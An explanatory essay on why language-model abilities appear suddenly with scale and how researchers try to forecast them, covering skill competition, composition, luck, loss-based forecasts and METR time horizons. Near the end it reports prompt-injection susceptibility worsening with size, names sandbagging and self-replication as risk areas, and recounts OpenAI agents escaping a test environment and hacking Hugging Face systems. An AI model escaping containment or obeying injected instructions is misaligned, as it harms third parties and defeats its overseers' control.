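In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues suppose that a model's knowledge comes in separate pieces, each of which it either has or lacks. They call these pieces quanta, after Max Planck's assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts. A piece might be a single fact, or a method such as the one needed to continue "2534 + 7261 =". Models learn the pieces that help most often first, and a larger model learns the same pieces as a smaller one, plus some that help less often.

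They also assume that usefulness falls off in a regular way. If p_k is the share of predictions that depend on the kth piece, then

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Say the loss on a prediction is b when the model lacks the relevant piece and a when it has it. After the model has learned n pieces, its average loss is about

$$L_n \approx a + \frac{b-a}{\alpha\,\zeta(\alpha+1)}\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where ζ(α+1) is a constant that makes the shares add up to 1. If every piece takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the model's size. The loss then falls towards its minimum as a power of size, as it does in the scaling laws.

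Here is a small example with α = 1, a = 0 and b = 1:

| Pieces learned | Predictions that depend on the latest piece | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 6.8% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.006% | 0.006 |

When the model learns the hundredth piece, its loss on the predictions that depend on it drops from 1 to 0 at once. But those are 6 predictions in 100,000, so the average barely moves. (Real language models have an α of about 0.08, so their loss falls far more slowly than in the table.)

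Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset with this structure. It has 500 subtasks, and in each one a small network must determine whether three specific digits in a string of 100 binary digits contain an odd number of ones. Some subtasks are much more common than others. As the researchers widened the network from 10 to 500 neurons, it went from failing a subtask to solving it at a fairly definite size, with more common subtasks generally solved at smaller sizes. The average loss fell smoothly throughout.

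The pattern is less clear in real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about ten million tokens for Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same text. On some tokens the loss dropped at one particular model size, but on most it fell at several. They suggest that predicting most tokens depends on many pieces at once, as height depends on many genes. They concede that gradual learning might be a simpler explanation, and that some of the sharp drops could be noise because each size had only one training run.

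The researchers also tried to find the pieces by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the smallest model's parameters. In one group, the tokens continued a numbered sequence. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24. This is weak support for the theory, which predicts 1.08, because the method is uncertain by at least 0.2.

GPT-3's accuracy at addition fell steeply with each extra digit, which suggests that addition is made up of many narrow skills, some of them too rarely useful for even the largest model to have learned. If addition were a single skill, GPT-3 should have added four-digit numbers about as well as three-digit ones. Researchers later found many narrow rules inside GPT-J, which fits this explanation.

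### How common tasks erase rare ones

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Larger Models Learn More* that a small model can't pick up a rare skill, even with long training, because it keeps forgetting what it has learned. A fixed order of learning doesn't explain this, since the small model would then just pick up the skill later.

They begin with a simplified network that has a limited number of slots and 32 tasks to share them. The value of giving a slot to one feature of a task is

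$$u = \pi\lambda$$

where π is how often the task comes up and λ is how much of the task that feature explains. Suppose one task makes up 95% of the examples and another 5%, and that in both the first feature is worth 1, the second 1/4, the third 1/9 and so on. The common task's features are then worth 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's best feature is worth 0.05, which puts it fifth. A network with four slots spends all of them on the common task, although it has plenty of room for the rare one if it had nothing else to learn. Training such networks ten times longer made no difference.

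The forgetting happens between examples. Each update pulls the parameters towards whatever the latest examples reward, and common tasks keep pulling for as long as the network has something left to learn about them. For a single neuron torn between two tasks, Huang and colleagues calculate how much of a rare lesson survives G updates on the common task:

$$\text{share remaining} \approx e^{-2\eta G}$$

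With an update size of η = 0.01, a narrower network retains about 14% of what it learned from an example of a rare task after 100 updates, and almost nothing after 500. A wider network has already learned nearly everything about the common tasks, so training on them changes it little, and it still retains what it learned about the rare task when the next example arrives.

To separate forgetting from a shortage of examples, the researchers withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 updates and then supplied all the missing examples at once, so the total stayed the same. Narrow networks learned a little each time and then forgot it, while wide ones kept building on what they had learned.

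### The same test in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained real language models with an open design called OLMo, in five sizes from about 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The training text was up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining data with an invented task mixed in. They gave each of 100 random words a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, two of these words are followed by a third that signals whether the first has the smaller number. In "address analyze pony", for example, "pony" means true. In the modular addition task, the third word stands for the sum of the first two with any hundreds dropped, so the words for 60 and 70 are followed by the word for 30. The researchers held back half of the 10,000 possible pairs for testing.

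The researchers varied the rate from about 1,000 examples in every batch of text to one example every ten batches. The larger models learned the tasks at much lower rates than the smaller ones. They also did well on pairs they had never seen, so they had worked out the hidden numbers rather than just memorising examples. On modular addition, only the larger models went from memorising to applying the rule, and only when examples were fairly common. The models also ended up worse at modular addition when the researchers supplied 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one per batch, although the total was the same.

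The interference is visible in the updates. For the neurons most involved in the comparison task, the researchers measured how closely each update matched the direction that would improve performance on the task, where 1 is an exact match and 0 is unrelated. In the 1-billion-parameter model, updates that included the task scored 0.08, and the part due to ordinary text scored almost exactly 0. In the 20-million-parameter model, ordinary text alone scored 0.10, give or take 0.09. It was changing those neurons more or less at random, so the model lost anything it learned about the task.

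This is the best evidence for any of the explanations, because the researchers controlled how often the task appeared and trained the models on otherwise ordinary text. However, the tasks are artificial, the experiment varied how common they were but not how complex, and the largest model is smaller than the GPT-3 models that suddenly improved at addition. Huang and colleagues present their explanation as a complement to others.

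### How rare were sums in GPT-3's training text?

OpenAI searched its training text for 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. If the same share held for all million such problems, the text contained about 8,500 of them in the layouts OpenAI searched for. Counting each once, that is roughly one per 35 million tokens, or one every 11 updates of the largest model. The lowest rate that Huang and colleagues tried was about one per 42 million tokens. Problems in other layouts would make the true rate higher, perhaps much higher, but three-digit addition was plausibly the kind of task that small models keep forgetting.

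Competition explains the broad order of GPT-3's results fairly well. Longer numbers are both rarer and harder, so accuracy should fall as numbers get longer, and multiplication should be learned late because it is more complex. Competition explains subtraction less well. Text presumably contains fewer subtractions than additions, yet GPT-3 was better at subtracting three-digit numbers than adding them. Subtraction would have to be less complex to make up for being rarer, perhaps because its answers are shorter.

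A comparison with Pythia also suggests that the training text matters. The Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters is almost the same size as GPT-3's 6.7-billion model, and both trained on about 300 billion tokens. The GPT-3 model got 12% of two-digit sums right, while Pythia got 77% in a later test. The gap may have several causes, because the two tests used different prompts and the models split numbers into tokens differently, but Pythia's training text may also have contained more arithmetic. Huang and colleagues suggest that adding examples of a skill may be a cheaper way to teach it than enlarging the model.

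### Longer training as a substitute for size

Part of a larger model's advantage is just that it learns more from the same text. Huang and colleagues separate this from the part that a smaller model could never match, even with unlimited text. A scaling law quoted by Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, which other researchers fitted to DeepMind's Chinchilla models, gives a rough idea of which part matters for GPT-3. It puts the avoidable loss, meaning the loss above the unpredictability of language itself, at

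$$\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 300 billion (GPT-3) | 0.31 |
| 13 billion | 300 billion (as trained) | 0.40 |
| 13 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.31 |
| 6.7 billion | 3.4 trillion | 0.31 |

On these figures, the 13-billion-parameter model could have matched GPT-3 if it had been trained on four to five times as much text. Only models with fewer than about 1.4 billion parameters would have fallen short however much text they were trained on. GPT-3 was trained on very little text for its size, so most of its avoidable loss came from the second term.

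The calculation is crude because OpenAI's models had a different tokenizer and different training text, and Huang and colleagues warn that such formulas may not hold for unlimited data. Two models with the same average loss could also differ on something that appears as rarely in text as a sum. But Du and colleagues found that models with equal loss did about equally well on their tests, whatever their size. Together, the calculation and this finding suggest that GPT-3's addition required either a large model or much more training text, and OpenAI had chosen the large model.

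### Combining skills

Many tasks need several skills at once, though Michaud and colleagues treat skills as independent. Arora and Goyal assume that every passage of text requires a handful of skills, picked at random from a very long list. For example, a reader needs grammar, a sense of cause and effect, and some knowledge of demonstrations to see that "they" means the councillors in the sentence "The councillors refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A model that lacks any of these skills will predict the text that follows less accurately.

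Arora and Goyal take the scaling law as given and ask what it implies, without trying to describe training. Under that law, when model and text both grow tenfold, the avoidable loss roughly halves. Arora and Goyal prove that, under their assumptions, the larger model is at least as good at pairs of skills as the smaller one was at single skills. Another tenfold increase extends this to groups of four skills.

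The proof works by joining passages at random, two at a time. If a model makes mistakes on 10% of single passages, it makes mistakes on at most 20% of the joined ones. If its error rate on single passages halves to 5%, its error rate on joined passages is at most 10%. When a single passage requires k skills, a joined passage requires 2k, which can be grouped into k random pairs. The argument that guaranteed a certain competence at single skills therefore guarantees the same competence at pairs of skills once the error rate has halved.

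Nobody could write out every combination of skills. 10,000 skills can form more than 400 trillion groups of four, over a thousand times the number of tokens in GPT-3's training data. A model that handles even a tenth of those groups must be combining skills that never appeared together in its training data.

However, the theorem guarantees only average behaviour in an idealised kind of text, and it implies very little about any particular combination. GPT-3's two largest models were trained on the same amount of text, so by the formula above the avoidable loss fell by only about a fifth from one to the other, well short of the half that the theorem needs for pairs. Yet accuracy on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80%, while accuracy on the test with three single digits rose only from 10% to 21%. Both tasks combine simpler steps, and the theory doesn't explain why the larger model learned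 one combination but mostly not the other.

### The order in which models learn

In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for such dependencies in real models. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones together, such as translating a word into French and putting it in uppercase. They tested ten open models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. They tested each model at about 20 points during training and recorded when it first reached 80% accuracy on each task.

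The models learned the tasks in much the same order. The rank correlation between two models' orders, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation, averaged 0.81 across all 45 pairs and never fell below 0.64. Copying came first, then simple changes to strings, then changes such as "run" to "running", then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Multi-step arithmetic came late.

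That agreement depends on using the same 80% mark for every model. The average correlation dropped to about 0.5 when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached a given fraction of its own best score. They argue that a fixed mark is the better measure, since a weak model can reach half of its own best score without being able to do the task.

In 54 of the 76 cases counted, the composite task emerged no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 it emerged before one part, and in three, all of which involved picking out the first letter of something, it emerged before both. The rule that composite tasks follow their parts is looser than it sounds, because a composite task that emerged at the same checkpoint as its parts counted as following them, and the checkpoints were usually around 20 billion tokens apart.

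Frequency could also explain the result, because a composite task is almost always rarer than its parts. For example, far more text contains French words than contains French words written in capitals on request. A model that learned everything strictly in order of frequency would show much the same pattern, even if no skill depended on another.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. For each task, the researchers extracted a set of internal values representing how a model carries it out, then used the similarities between these sets to reconstruct the learning curves of composite tasks they had left out. The average error was between 7 and 20 percentage points, depending on the model, but rose to between 19 and 32 when they used only simple tasks for the comparison. So composite tasks develop alike in a way that their parts don't account for. Perhaps models have to learn to chain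 steps together as a separate skill, which would explain why GPT-3 could do small sums but not two in a row.

The study provides less evidence about arithmetic itself, because its sums are tiny, like 5 + 3, and the basic test has only ten questions. It also follows models through training and doesn't compare finished models of different sizes, so its results apply to size only if a larger model develops in the same way but gets further. Scores on most tasks that involved spelling a word backwards stayed near zero throughout training, which closely matches GPT-3's results.

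### Luck

All of this assumes that a model of a given size would learn the same things if its developers trained it again. But when Zhao and colleagues trained small addition models of the same size many times, some could add numbers longer than those in training and others couldn't.

A model still needs a minimum size to learn to add longer numbers. Single-layer models added numbers of familiar lengths perfectly but always failed on longer ones, however wide the researchers made them. Successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, though most runs at that size still failed, and the typical run succeeded only in larger models. Between those two sizes, a model is big enough to succeed, but whether it does depends on chance.

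Adding examples had much the same effect as adding parameters. Zhao and colleagues trained versions of a partly randomised 500-million-parameter language model on data containing different shares of exam questions. When the share was 5%, almost every version failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10% the versions split into two groups, and above 20% they all succeeded. The larger model needed a much smaller share of exam questions. These results fit Huang and colleagues' account. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that skills compete for limited capacity in a small model, and that the starting values and the order of the data determine which ones it learns.

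A larger model can also be consistently wrong. The researchers trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler false one. Three-layer models scored about 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers, following neither rule reliably. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the false rule.

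Luck could account for part of GPT-3's record. Scores on addition and subtraction of two- and three-digit numbers all jumped in the same model, the one with 13 billion parameters, as they would if that training run happened to go well. But a skill shared by all four tests would produce the same pattern. Luck is a weaker explanation for partial success, such as a score of 55% on two-digit sums, and it doesn't explain why GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers but rarely five-digit ones.

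This evidence comes from small models and from language models that the researchers had partly scrambled and retrained. The addition test was also unusually hard, since it used longer numbers than any in the training data. Results tend to vary much less between training runs when the test problems resemble the training data, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how well GPT-3's training data covered three-digit sums.

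### Where the explanations disagree

Researchers disagree most sharply over whether a model must learn some skills before others. In the quantization model, each skill is learned independently, and one that is half as common takes twice as long to learn. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) describes a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another at a steady pace. The two predict different scaling laws: in the Domino model, the loss falls at the same rate with longer training as with larger size, whereas in the quantization model size helps more. The Domino model's prediction seems closer to published results, though the paper doesn't claim that it describes scaling fully. Under the quantization model, a language model learns to add once it has seen enough sums, but under the Domino model, extra sums may do little until it has learned the skills that come before addition.

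Retraining GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter model would help distinguish these explanations. If competition was the obstacle, putting ten times as many sums in the same amount of text should make the model add much better. If the obstacle was luck, some repeated runs on the original text should produce a model that can add. If the model needed to learn simpler skills first, extra sums should help less than extra practice with carrying and place value.

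## Can an ability be predicted before a model is built?

An ability is much easier to forecast when smaller models already have a little of it, because researchers can measure how fast it improves and extend the trend. If every existing model fails completely, they have no trend to extend and need an indirect method.

### Extending a trend from smaller models

The best-known forecast of this kind is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). GPT-4's training run was too large to tune by trial and error, so OpenAI wanted to know in advance how it would turn out. It trained small models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted a curve to their loss:

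$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

Here C is the computation used in training, b is negative, and c is the loss that would remain no matter how much computation OpenAI used. The test text was OpenAI's own program code, which it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the run began, without looking at partial results, and GPT-4's final loss matched the prediction.

OpenAI also tried to forecast an ability, solving the Python programming problems in a collection called HumanEval. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. For a group of problems, OpenAI found roughly this relationship:

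$$-\,\text{average of } \ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha C^{-k}$$

Suppose that each tenfold increase in computation halves the left-hand side. With invented numbers, that gives:

| Computation, relative to the final model | Left-hand side | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1/1,000 | 4 | 2% |
| 1/100 | 2 | 14% |
| 1/10 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% |

Someone who had trained only the two smallest models could predict a 61% pass rate for a larger one, even though the small models' own rates, 0.03% and 2%, look like failure.

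For the real forecast, OpenAI used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The report has a graph for only the third-easiest group, where GPT-4 did almost exactly as predicted. OpenAI writes that the other forecasts were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. It gives no figures for the size of the errors.

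Some problems had to be left out because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. Every small model has to solve every problem at least once in many attempts, so the method can't be used to predict an ability that the small models lack altogether. Performance on multiple-choice tests is harder to forecast for a different reason. Schaeffer and colleagues traced the difficulty to the probabilities of the wrong options.

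### The same formula on GPT-3's sums

OpenAI's formula would have predicted some of GPT-3's arithmetic and badly missed the rest. The GPT-3 models' training computation grew roughly in proportion to their size. Fitting the formula to the few-shot scores of the 6.7- and 13-billion-parameter models, and extending it to 175 billion, gives these percentages:

| Test | 13 billion, actual | 175 billion, forecast | 175 billion, actual |
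|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 55.5 | over 99 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 8.4 | 82 | 80.4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 9.2 | 82 | 94.2 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 7.1 | 12 | 29.2 |
| Four-digit addition | 0.4 | 3 | 25.5 |

The forecasts are fairly good for the tests on which the 13-billion-parameter model had clearly begun to improve, and far too low for the other two. Using the 125-million and 6.7-billion models instead would have given about 2% for three-digit addition. (This is a rough exercise. Two points are very few for fitting a curve, and the near-perfect forecast for three-digit addition must owe something to luck.)

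### Fine-tuning small models to see further ahead

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder case, in which every available model scores no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability show up in weaker models than prompting does, and that more fine-tuning examples make it show up in weaker models still. That gives a forecaster a trend to extend:

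1. Take saved copies of a small model from different points in its training, so that their losses differ.
2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of data for the task, down to a few hundred examples.
3. For each amount of data, estimate the loss at which accuracy starts to rise.
4. Extend that trend down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

In symbols, a model with pretraining loss L, fine-tuned on D examples, has

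$$\text{accuracy} = B + A\,\max(E(D) - L,\ 0), \qquad E(D) = k(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C$$

Accuracy stays at its floor, B, until the loss falls to E(D), then rises linearly as the loss falls further. The researchers fit all the constants together and use the fit to find E for a prompt.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, a series of open models, making forecasts from copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and checking them against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The tasks were MMLU, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical). On all four, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the actual loss. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, doubling a model's size lowers its loss by about 0.1, so the forecasts were useful but not exact.

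Snell and colleagues then removed the best copies to see how early a forecast could succeed. On MMLU, forecasts worked using models trained with 4.3 times less computation than the first model to show the ability, and on GSM8K with 3.9 times less. The factor was only 2.3 on CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. Forecasts from weaker copies missed, some by a wide margin. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though others from both stronger and weaker copies succeeded. The researchers also compared several formulas for E(D) on the same four tasks, which probably makes the one they recommend look more accurate than it is.

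Even the largest of Meta's Llama 2 models, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16% of the difficult programming problems in a collection called APPS. In their one forecast about a model that didn't exist, Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve these problems would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody can check this without training a larger model on the same data.

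Predicting abilities up to four times ahead in computation would not have been enough to forecast those of GPT-3's 175-billion-parameter model from the 13-billion-parameter one, because the larger model used about thirteen times as much computation. The method also requires someone to name the ability first and collect training examples of it, so it can't be used to find an ability that nobody has thought of.

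### Predicting one test from others

In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) used public models trained by others to fill the gaps between model sizes. They collected scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks, and looked for a few combinations of scores that would account for most of the differences between models.

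One combination, a kind of overall average, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasised mathematics and programming, brought this to about 97%. With S₁, S₂ and S₃ as a model's values on the three combinations, the forecast for a new test is

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers fitted the constants on 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. Their targets included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent, among them three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The forecasts were close, and much better than forecasts based on training computation alone. In May 2024 they published their formulas, and that September they checked them on 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. The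 formulas still worked.

For arithmetic, the researchers had to lower their cutoff for a "weaker" model from about a quarter of GPT-3's training computation to a quarter of that. By 2024, so many models below the usual cutoff were already nearly perfect at these problems that the forecast would have been trivial. Evidently, the amount of computation a model needs to learn subtraction isn't fixed.

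The formula uses test scores as inputs, so it can't be applied directly to a model that hasn't been built. Ruan and colleagues partly get round this, because within one family of models the three combinations rise steadily with the logarithm of computation. A developer who repeats an old training recipe on a larger scale could forecast the combinations first and then the ability. But a new recipe has its own slope, which the forecaster won't know yet. The method also still needs some of the weaker models to do slightly better than chance.

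### Trends that reverse

A contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize collected tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of them, "hindsight neglect", the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet, given the odds and the result. In all the solved examples in the prompt, the good bets win and the bad ones lose. The final question breaks this pattern, for example with a sensible bet that loses. A model that learned "winning means the bet was right" from the examples will answer that question incorrectly.

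Accuracy on this task fell as models grew, until GPT-4 did well. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted the opposite, and OpenAI used the task as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found the same reversal on six of the contest's eleven tasks once the models were large enough. A likely reason is that each of these tasks contains an easier task that acts as a distraction. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one, and large models do the intended one.

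Adding one solved example to the prompt made the downward trends on all the tasks level off or turn upwards. So a trend can depend on the prompt as well as on the models.

The opposite reversal is more worrying. In prompt injection, a text the model is supposed to process contains an instruction the model should ignore. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) reports that as models grew, they first got better at ignoring such instructions and then got worse. A developer who had tested only small models might have concluded that size would solve the problem.

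### How often forecasts from loss hold

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data on predicting test scores from pretraining loss. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. A different curve might fit the other 61%, but a forecaster would have to know beforehand which curve to use.

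*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, also calls the record mixed, but it reports that models trained on the same data have about equal abilities when their loss is equal, even if they differ in size, architecture or tokenizer. This agrees with Du and colleagues' work on loss thresholds. The finding is of limited help in predicting what a new generation of models can do, because developers usually change the data too, and because no earlier model has reached the new model's loss.

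### A steady trend in the length of tasks

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks a broader quantity than any single ability. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, defined a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person takes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the procedure. METR times people on each task, runs the model on it about eight times, and fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

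$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a - b\ln t)$$

Here t is the human time. The curve crosses 50% at t = e^{a/b}, and that is the time horizon.

In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour. In January 2026, it estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (METR, 2026).

Growth has been regular enough to make forecasts useful, but it has also sped up. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from March 2025 would have given about 3 hours for early 2026, but METR's estimate for Anthropic's new model at that time, Claude Opus 4.6, was about 12 hours. Shortly before that estimate, one forecaster who allowed for a faster recent trend predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a likely range of about 15 to 40.

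The measurements are rough. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon. METR had few tasks left that the newest models couldn't do. In March, METR (2026) added that errors in the human task times might be inflating the best models' horizons. Correcting them might lower the figures by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. A later METR report is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

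A long time horizon on METR's tasks also doesn't guarantee success in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a post from November 2026, estimates that agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. A model with a horizon of about 12 hours should complete well over half of such tasks. Naam uses these data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that real work is messier than tasks a program can grade, and that the gap is widening. The comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to hand over and may choose harder ones as the agents improve.

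The success rates behind OpenAI's average also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

### OpenAI's published loss figures

In November 2026, OpenAI also published the losses of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on its internal code. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, matches some of these losses with abilities. The third column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gives to the actual next token.

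| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the next token | Ability noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A 2026 model | 0.76 | 47% | Major new results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these levels, and he says of the next ones that "we may not be testing for them today". In 2023 OpenAI planned to register forecasts for a range of abilities before each large training run. Three years later it could roughly predict a model's loss, but not what the model would be able to do. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where".

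Loss also doesn't measure what a model gains after pretraining. thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's graph, although the later model is far more capable. The improvement came mostly from further training and written reasoning. Between those releases, GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

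Averages of test scores can hide a new ability, just as the loss does. If an index averages 1,000 tests and a model goes from 0 to 100% on one of them, the index rises by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice on a graph. If none of the tests measures the ability, the index doesn't move at all. In both cases, the average can still match its forecast.

### Testing for abilities nobody expected

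Developers mostly test for dangers they have already thought of. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names three areas with established tests: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also lists areas for which OpenAI was still developing tests, including long-range autonomy, self-replication and deliberately doing badly on evaluations. A risk has to meet five criteria to join the first three, and one is that OpenAI can measure it.

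OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for these abilities. A model that reaches "High" could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI won't release it without sufficient safeguards. A model that reaches "Critical" could create new ways of causing severe harm, and it needs safeguards during development.

This works only if somebody already suspects that the ability might exist. OpenAI reportedly learned from a user's tweet that GPT-3 could make websites in JavaScript. That ability was harmless, but users could also be the first to discover a dangerous one after release if nobody had tested for it.

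Assuming that a model has an ability it lacks causes a different problem. A business impressed by GPT-3's news articles might have let it add up invoices. Today, a manager who sees an agent monitor training runs reliably might let it write the code that serves a model to customers, a task it usually fails. The failure may not be obvious. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. The risk is greater when the assumed ability is a safeguard, such as ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page.

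Many people have to try many things to find a model's unsuspected abilities. A narrower test can check an assumed ability, but it must closely resemble the real job and include its hard cases. GPT-3 would have looked perfect at addition if tested only on two-digit sums, though it often got sums with longer numbers wrong.

Developers can take some precautions without predicting which abilities a model will have. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and hacked systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company has since then trained its most advanced models without live internet access, had its strongest models try to break out of the containment, and monitored every internal use that involves tools. A model must also pass one safety review to move from research to use by staff, and another before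 release. Containment and monitoring can limit the damage from an ability that the tests missed, although containment can also fail, as it did in the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI also wants to use the loss as a warning. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), it has proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other tests, and cross them only once they have shown that their safeguards are good enough. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. Using the loss this way is sensible because a developer can forecast from the loss curve roughly when a model will reach an unfamiliar level of loss, and can prepare without knowing what the model will be able to do. A limit on loss alone would have missed the 2025 jump in hacking scores, so the other tests matter as much as the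 loss.
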